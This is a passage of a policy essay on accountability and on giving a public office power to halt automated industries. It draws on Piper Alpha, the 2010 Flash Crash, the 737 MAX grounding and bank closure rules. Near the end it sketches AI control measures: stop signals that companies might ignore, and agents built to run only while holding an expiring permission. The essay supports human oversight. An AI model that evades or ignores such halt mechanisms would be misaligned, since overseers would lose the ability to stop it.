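Naming someone can also make things worse if it mainly gives others somebody to blame. In September 2026, a panel of 29 AI experts assembled by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group discussed whether organisations should treat agents as autonomous decision makers. According to SmarterArticles, 72% agreed that responsible governance would fail if organisations did so. The article about the panel recommended both naming "a human accountable for every decision" and governing the whole system of developers and users. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than changing the system.

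The Piper Alpha litigation is a warning that blame can fall on individual workers. In 1997, after a long civil trial over who should bear the costs, a Scottish judge ruled that negligence by two workers had caused the accident. One had failed to tighten the bolts on a cover where the safety valve had been, and the other had restarted the pump without checking its status. Both died that night, and the second was last seen putting on breathing apparatus to try to start the fire pumps. Cullen had criticised Occidental's system for recording maintenance, which made it hard for the night shift to learn that the valve was missing, but prosecutors never charged the company.

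The ruling may have been correct about who did what, but holding those two men responsible could do little to make the next platform safer, because they did not control the records system, the exercises or the decision to keep producing. The worker nearest a failure often becomes a "moral crumple zone" in this way, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

To judge whether a named person is a scapegoat, we can ask what would have happened if she had tried to stop the work. Suppose the quarry calls Ana its "water executive" but requires a board vote before anyone closes a pump. If she asks for a vote and loses, she has done her job, and the directors who outvoted her should answer for the pumping. But if the company kept no record of her request, she would have trouble proving she asked. A named person therefore needs the authority to stop the work first and explain afterwards,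 or at least a written reply from whoever overrules her.

The responsible-officer doctrine gives a named person some protection, because powerlessness is a defence. An employee whose company makes her the "owner" of an AI agent has no such protection if the company dismisses her. Article 26 at least requires the user of a high-risk system to give the overseer the authority she needs, but it does not specify whether she may stop a profitable system when her manager disagrees.

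A person with real authority may also use it too cautiously. On the earlier figures, an official who considers only the blame she would face waits until she is 83% sure of harm, and an executive whose bonus depends on production may wait longer. The offshore rule's ban on reprisals makes it less risky for her to order a halt that proves mistaken, while personal liability makes it riskier to miss a halt that was needed. A named person probably needs both, since liability alone might only lead her to keep better records of why she did nothing.

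### Where the named person's power ends

Oil from both Claymore and Tartan had been flowing into the same fire. When the director on land finally ordered Claymore to stop, he could not do the same for Tartan, because another company, Texaco, ran it. He urged Texaco to empty its gas line and told Claymore's manager to radio Tartan.

The head of an AI laboratory faces the same limit and must also consider rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that it judged to be a critical risk if another laboratory had already released a similar one. OpenAI's framework attaches conditions, including that the company must disclose the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Still, the policy is close to the director's excuse that someone else would have pumped the water, except that OpenAI wrote it down in advance. Even if the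 people who run OpenAI's halt system are willing to use it, a rival could still release a similar model.

The American offshore rules contain a partial answer. When several facilities are attached to each other, or work close together on one operation, the operator must name one person with ultimate authority over all of them. Even if a drilling rig and a production platform belong to different companies, that person can tell both to stop without having to persuade anyone, and nobody has to guess whether the other facility is about to act.

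This works because one operator is in charge of the whole job and can write her authority into its contracts with the others. The quarries have no operator above them. Each of the ten could give an excellent water executive full power over its own pumps, and the wells could still run dry while each executive waited for the others to act. A production web would have the same problem at a much larger scale, and its member companies would have little reason to give an outsider power over all of them.

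## Giving a public body the power to halt

The ten companies would probably never appoint an outsider who could stop all of them, but a legislature could. Thompson recommends a step in this direction. He thinks investigators should identify as many of the people who made mistakes as they can, but that someone should also be responsible for the structure that let those mistakes add up to a disaster.

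### Thompson's overseers

Thompson calls this design responsibility. It works in three steps:

1. After a failure, investigators separate the mistakes of individuals from faults in how the organisation, or a group of organisations, works.
2. The government or the company names particular people as overseers, who monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes.
3. If the structure fails again, everybody knows whom to blame, even if many other people caused the harm.

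In the dry region, an overseer's job would be to watch the total.

Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, and he bases both conditions on familiar excuses. An overseer whom the industry can pressure may say she had no choice, and one who knows little about the industry may say she had no idea. But "knowing more may require depending more", he writes, since people mostly learn how an organisation works by spending years inside it and making friends who pass on information.

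The agency that supervised offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster lacked independence. It had to promote drilling as well as regulate it, and its top officials had cosy relationships with the oil companies. The government later split it into three. Thompson doubts that this is enough, because the people who know most about drilling tend to share the industry's outlook. He would add a citizens' council that could challenge the experts. He admits the irony of treating a problem of many hands by creating more hands, but the new ones would have "more precisely defined responsibilities" and no conflicting tasks.

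These overseers would mostly monitor and recommend. Thompson himself describes how the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 proposed a national intelligence director, who never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job needed. A water overseer would therefore also need the authority to halt, which some public bodies already have over share trading, aircraft and banks.

### Pausing a market

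On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. Every minute the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' account of what followed. High-frequency traders, whose software trades in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them too. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. The price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and by then hardly any buyers were left.

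At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the investment company's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising.

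A single recovery after a pause does not prove that the pause caused it. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses because traders then have to prepare their orders for a common reopening instead of racing to trade ahead of each other. An advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee worried five seconds could be too short after major news.

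The pause covered only futures. In the next few minutes, buyers for many individual shares disappeared too. More than 20,000 trades that afternoon went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and some shares sold for a penny. American exchanges had a circuit breaker for the whole stock market, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which had fallen only about 9%.

The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts how exchanges had repeatedly struggled to set this threshold. They introduced the breaker after the crash of 1987 and set the threshold in index points, so as share prices rose, a given number of points became a smaller percentage fall. In October 1997 a drop of 350 points, only 4.5%, stopped trading for half an hour, and a further drop closed the market early. Regulators' staff concluded that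 the threshold was far too low, since the market had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then moved to 10%, which was too high for the flash crash to trigger the breaker.

Since 2012, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close has stopped all American share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Trading in an individual share pauses for five minutes if the share cannot trade within a set price band for 15 seconds. This rule replaced one that a single mistaken trade could trigger, according to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*.

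The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020 as Covid spread, once just one second after the market opened. Each time, more than 9,000 stocks stopped trading. The Chicago exchange learned of the halts on a conference call and then stopped its futures by hand, which took about a minute. Some 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but its members were largely reviewing their own rule, since they came from the exchanges and their regulator, with advisers from trading firms. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed effects. Prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but people also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

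Another worry is that traders rush to sell when they see a halt coming. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. On its fourth day the market fell so fast that trading ended within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the breaker that night. The American halts in 2020 showed no clear sign of such a rush.

### Grounding an aircraft

A computer can check whether an index has fallen 7%, but deciding whether a type of aircraft is safe takes judgement. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after takeoff and killed 157, as the Flight Safety Foundation records. Flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes.

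| Date in March 2019 | Who acted |
|---|---|
| 11 | China and Indonesia ground the MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets it keep flying. |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia and Britain ban it, and the European Union's regulator follows at 19:00 UTC. The FAA says it has no basis for a grounding. |
| 13 | Canada bans it. Boeing recommends a grounding, President Trump announces one and the FAA issues the order. |

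Regulators required different amounts of proof before grounding the 737 Max. EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), the European order, took effect while the exact causes of the crashes were still under investigation. The FAA waited for evidence linking the crashes. Its notice a week later (FAA, 2019) explained that new information had shown similarities between them. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that a government review found no sign that FAA managers had overruled staff who wanted to act sooner, and that the managers had been waiting for better data.

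The delay after the Lion Air crash did far more harm, because a second MAX crashed 132 days later. Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated the risk at 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. A House committee later published the same analysis, which projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and reminded pilots how to respond if the software misfired.

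The FAA had trouble meeting both of Thompson's conditions. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing employees also did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and HSToday reports that the inspector general found this arrangement did not make them independent enough. Because the FAA had approved the MAX, grounding it meant admitting that the approval might have been a mistake.

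Once the FAA decided to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, its *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) took effect at once. Planes in the air could land but not take off again. The fleet stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Regulators and investigators identified seven safety issues, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), and airlines had to fix each plane and retrain their pilots before flying it again.

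The FAA left mostly passengers flying in America at risk for two extra days, because other regulators could close their airspace to the 737 MAX without its permission. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reports that dozens of countries had already done so by the time the FAA acted. Independent regulators with overlapping powers therefore provide some protection against a timid one, but they also make it slower to resume. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

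### Closing a bank

American bank regulators once had as much discretion as the FAA. In the 1980s they let many insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping the banks would recover. Some of these banks gambled with government-insured deposits, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress therefore wrote rules for "prompt corrective action", which tell regulators what to do as a bank's capital shrinks. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

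1. A bank that falls below the normal minimum must limit its growth and submit a plan for raising more capital.
2. If it falls well below the minimum, its regulator must do more, such as making it sell shares or replace its directors.
3. When its capital falls to 2% of its assets, the regulator must have someone take over the bank within 90 days, unless the regulator can show in writing that something else would work better.

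The word "must" also protects the official. If she closes a bank with $1 billion in assets and $20 million in capital, she is following a statute, and the owners will find it harder to blame her.

The rules did not prevent heavy losses after 2008. In *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that every bank that failed after going through the process cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it. A bank's capital falls late because its accounts show losses only some time after its loans have gone bad. Examiners had often noticed the trouble earlier but acted on it inconsistently. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, still counted as well capitalised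 when regulators closed it in September 2008.

An official can also get round a strict rule by changing the measurement. In May 2008 a regional director at the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a Californian savings bank, count $18 million received that month as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category and free of restrictions. The bank failed two months later. The office got its funding from fees on the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone paid more than a tenth of them. Congress later abolished the office.

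| | Share trading | 737 MAX | Failing banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Evidence of danger, as the regulator judges it | Capital falls below set levels |
| Who decides | Nobody on the day; exchanges wrote the rule and regulators approved it | Each country's regulator | The bank's regulator, within legal deadlines |
| Speed | Seconds, or about a minute for futures | Three days after the second crash in the United States | Up to 90 days after capital falls to 2% |
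| Cost of a false alarm | Usually 15 minutes without trading | Idle planes and cancelled flights | Owners lose a bank that might have recovered |
| How activity resumes | Automatically, with an auction for each share | When the regulator approves the repairs | Another bank usually takes over within days |

### An office for the ten companies

Suppose the legislature sets up a halting office for the dry region, with one director. To track total pumping, the office needs every well to have a meter that reports directly to it, because companies could misdate figures they sent in themselves, as IndyMac did. The office should also measure the water level. But the level, like a bank's capital, shows trouble late, so the director should act mainly on how much water the companies are pumping and on new permits and orders that will increase pumping.

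Her threshold has to leave time to act. If the office needs a year to notice a problem and another year to make the companies comply, the water will fall 40 units in the meantime, which is acceptable with 400 units to spare. But if automated companies doubled their pumping every year, they would pump 240 units next year and 480 the year after. Nature would replace 200 over those two years, so the aquifer would fall by 520. An office that took two years to act would be too late even if it started today. It would still have time if it had daily readings and its orders took effect within a day.

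Under a simple rule, whenever the companies are on course to pump more than nature replaces, each could pump only its share of the replaceable amount, which is now 10 units. The office should recalculate that amount regularly, because fixed numbers go out of date, as the exchanges found with index points. A cut from 12 units to 10 costs the ten companies $3.3 million a year, and the wells are worth $100 million, so a year's cut is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the wells by more than about 3 percentage points. An official who feared blame might wait for much stronger evidence, so the legislature should write the rule into the statute and require her to follow it.

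No legislature can list every danger in advance, so the director also needs discretion to order a temporary cut when something unexpected happens. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow this only after a serious incident, which is like letting an aviation regulator ground planes only after the first crash.

The order should apply to every well over the aquifer, including new ones, rather than to a list of ten companies. If it covered only the quarries, buyers could switch to a concrete plant next door that was still pumping, much as shares kept falling in the flash crash while futures trading was paused. The office should also practise halting. The systems that carry price data between American exchanges test the halt signal four times a year, and the exchanges must join at least two of the tests.

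If AI agents run the pumps and place the orders, a halt has to reach their software. The office could send a stop signal, but a company might miss or ignore it. It would be safer to build the agents to work only while they hold an unexpired permission from the office. Someone who blocked new permissions could then shut down the whole region, so each should last long enough, perhaps a week, for engineers to repair a fault or fight off an attack.

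Like the traders in China, companies that expect a cut may hurry to act first, in their case by pumping more. They would have even more reason to if the office based each company's limit on its past use. Lawyers in California complained that the Pasadena decision, which divided the aquifer partly by past use, had led to a "race to the pumphouse." Equal limits, or limits based on use before anyone proposed the law, avoid this.

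The director should not need anyone's consent to order a halt, because requiring it would tend to recreate the responsibility gap. A court can still review her order after it takes effect. The statute might make each discretionary order expire after 90 days unless a court renews it. It should then send every order to the court automatically, so that the court alone decides whether it continues. If the director had to request renewal, she could quietly let an order lapse, and the same gap would open.

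Someone must also review the cases in which she does not order a halt. When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large enough sum, American law requires an inspector general to investigate why the regulator did not prevent the loss. The dry region could require a similar report whenever the water fell below a set level. The households could also sue to enforce a mandatory threshold, because *Heckler v. Chaney* left room for courts to review an agency's inaction when a statute gives it definite guidelines.

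Thompson worries that each layer of overseers will need another layer above it, so he would give the upper body a different task. For bond ratings, he favours an independent board that would choose which agency rates each new bond but would not review the ratings. A board for the halting office could appoint the director, check the meters and set the figure for how much water nature replaces, but have no vote on halts. Some of its members should come from the households. A levy fixed by law should pay for the office. The staff who issue permits should work elsewhere, so that the director never has to admit that her own approval was a mistake.

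### When people depend on what the office stops

In each of these halts, people could manage without what was stopped. Shops stay open during a 15-minute pause in share trading. When the 737 MAX was grounded, airlines still had other planes, and when a bank fails, another usually serves its customers within days. But if a production web supplied most of a region's food, halting it might leave people with no other supplier.

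Suppose the web supplies 80% of the region's food, and warehouses hold enough to feed everyone for 30 days. If the web were halted and other suppliers kept working at their usual rate, the stocks would last about five weeks. The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. For the same stocks to last that long, the region could depend on the web for only about 5% of its food, unless other suppliers could increase their output quickly.

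A halting office for a production web would therefore need a second threshold, based on how long people could live without the web. If that time became shorter than a repair was likely to take, the office would limit the web's growth or require people to keep other suppliers in business. This would add a specific limit, and a required response to crossing it, to the oversight that Critch and Russell proposed. It would be expensive, because spare farms and factories would stand partly idle for years, and companies would call them a waste.

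The dry region is an easier case because no one has to shut down completely. Each company would still pump five sixths of its usual amount, and gravel would become a little scarcer. The director could order that halt many times before the halts together did as much damage as losing the wells once.

The MAX grounding also spread from country to country more easily than a halt of automated companies would, because a country that kept the MAX flying gained little and risked a crash on its own territory. If some countries halted automated companies, a country that let them continue might gain the others' business, as happens in Critch's story.

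### Too powerful or too timid

An official who can stop a whole economy could abuse that power, for example by threatening companies to get favours or closing the rivals of a friend's business. Governments have misused similar powers. During the protests of January 2011, the Egyptian government had internet providers disconnect most of the country for about five days.

Some limits reduce this danger while still letting her act alone. A rule that she can only lower everyone's limit by the same proportion would keep her from singling out one company, and a rule that she can cut production but never direct it would keep her from using the office to run the economy. She should also have to publish her reasons the day she acts. Independence from politicians is harder to guarantee, since an American president can dismiss most agency heads. The president himself announced the MAX grounding (Reints,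 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). His involvement sped up that halt, but another president could prevent one.

In the three real cases, hesitating to halt did more damage than halting too readily. Investors lost part of an afternoon's trading when the market closed early in 1997, while delays contributed to 157 deaths in Ethiopia and billions of dollars in bank losses. But these cases may not show how great the risk of abuse is, because none of the bodies could stop more than one industry. An office with power over the whole economy would be much more attractive to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

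It therefore makes sense to require more agreement for larger halts, as American securities law already does. The 15-minute pause is automatic. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption* (2020) also describes a discretionary power that lets the Securities and Exchange Commission suspend all share trading for up to 90 days, but only if the president confirms that he does not disapprove.

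The director of a halting office could have the power to cut production by a sixth on her own but need the cabinet's consent to stop it completely. If she never asked for that consent, there would be a responsibility gap. That gap is easier to accept for a complete shutdown than for the first small cut, which one person must be able to order while it would still do little harm.
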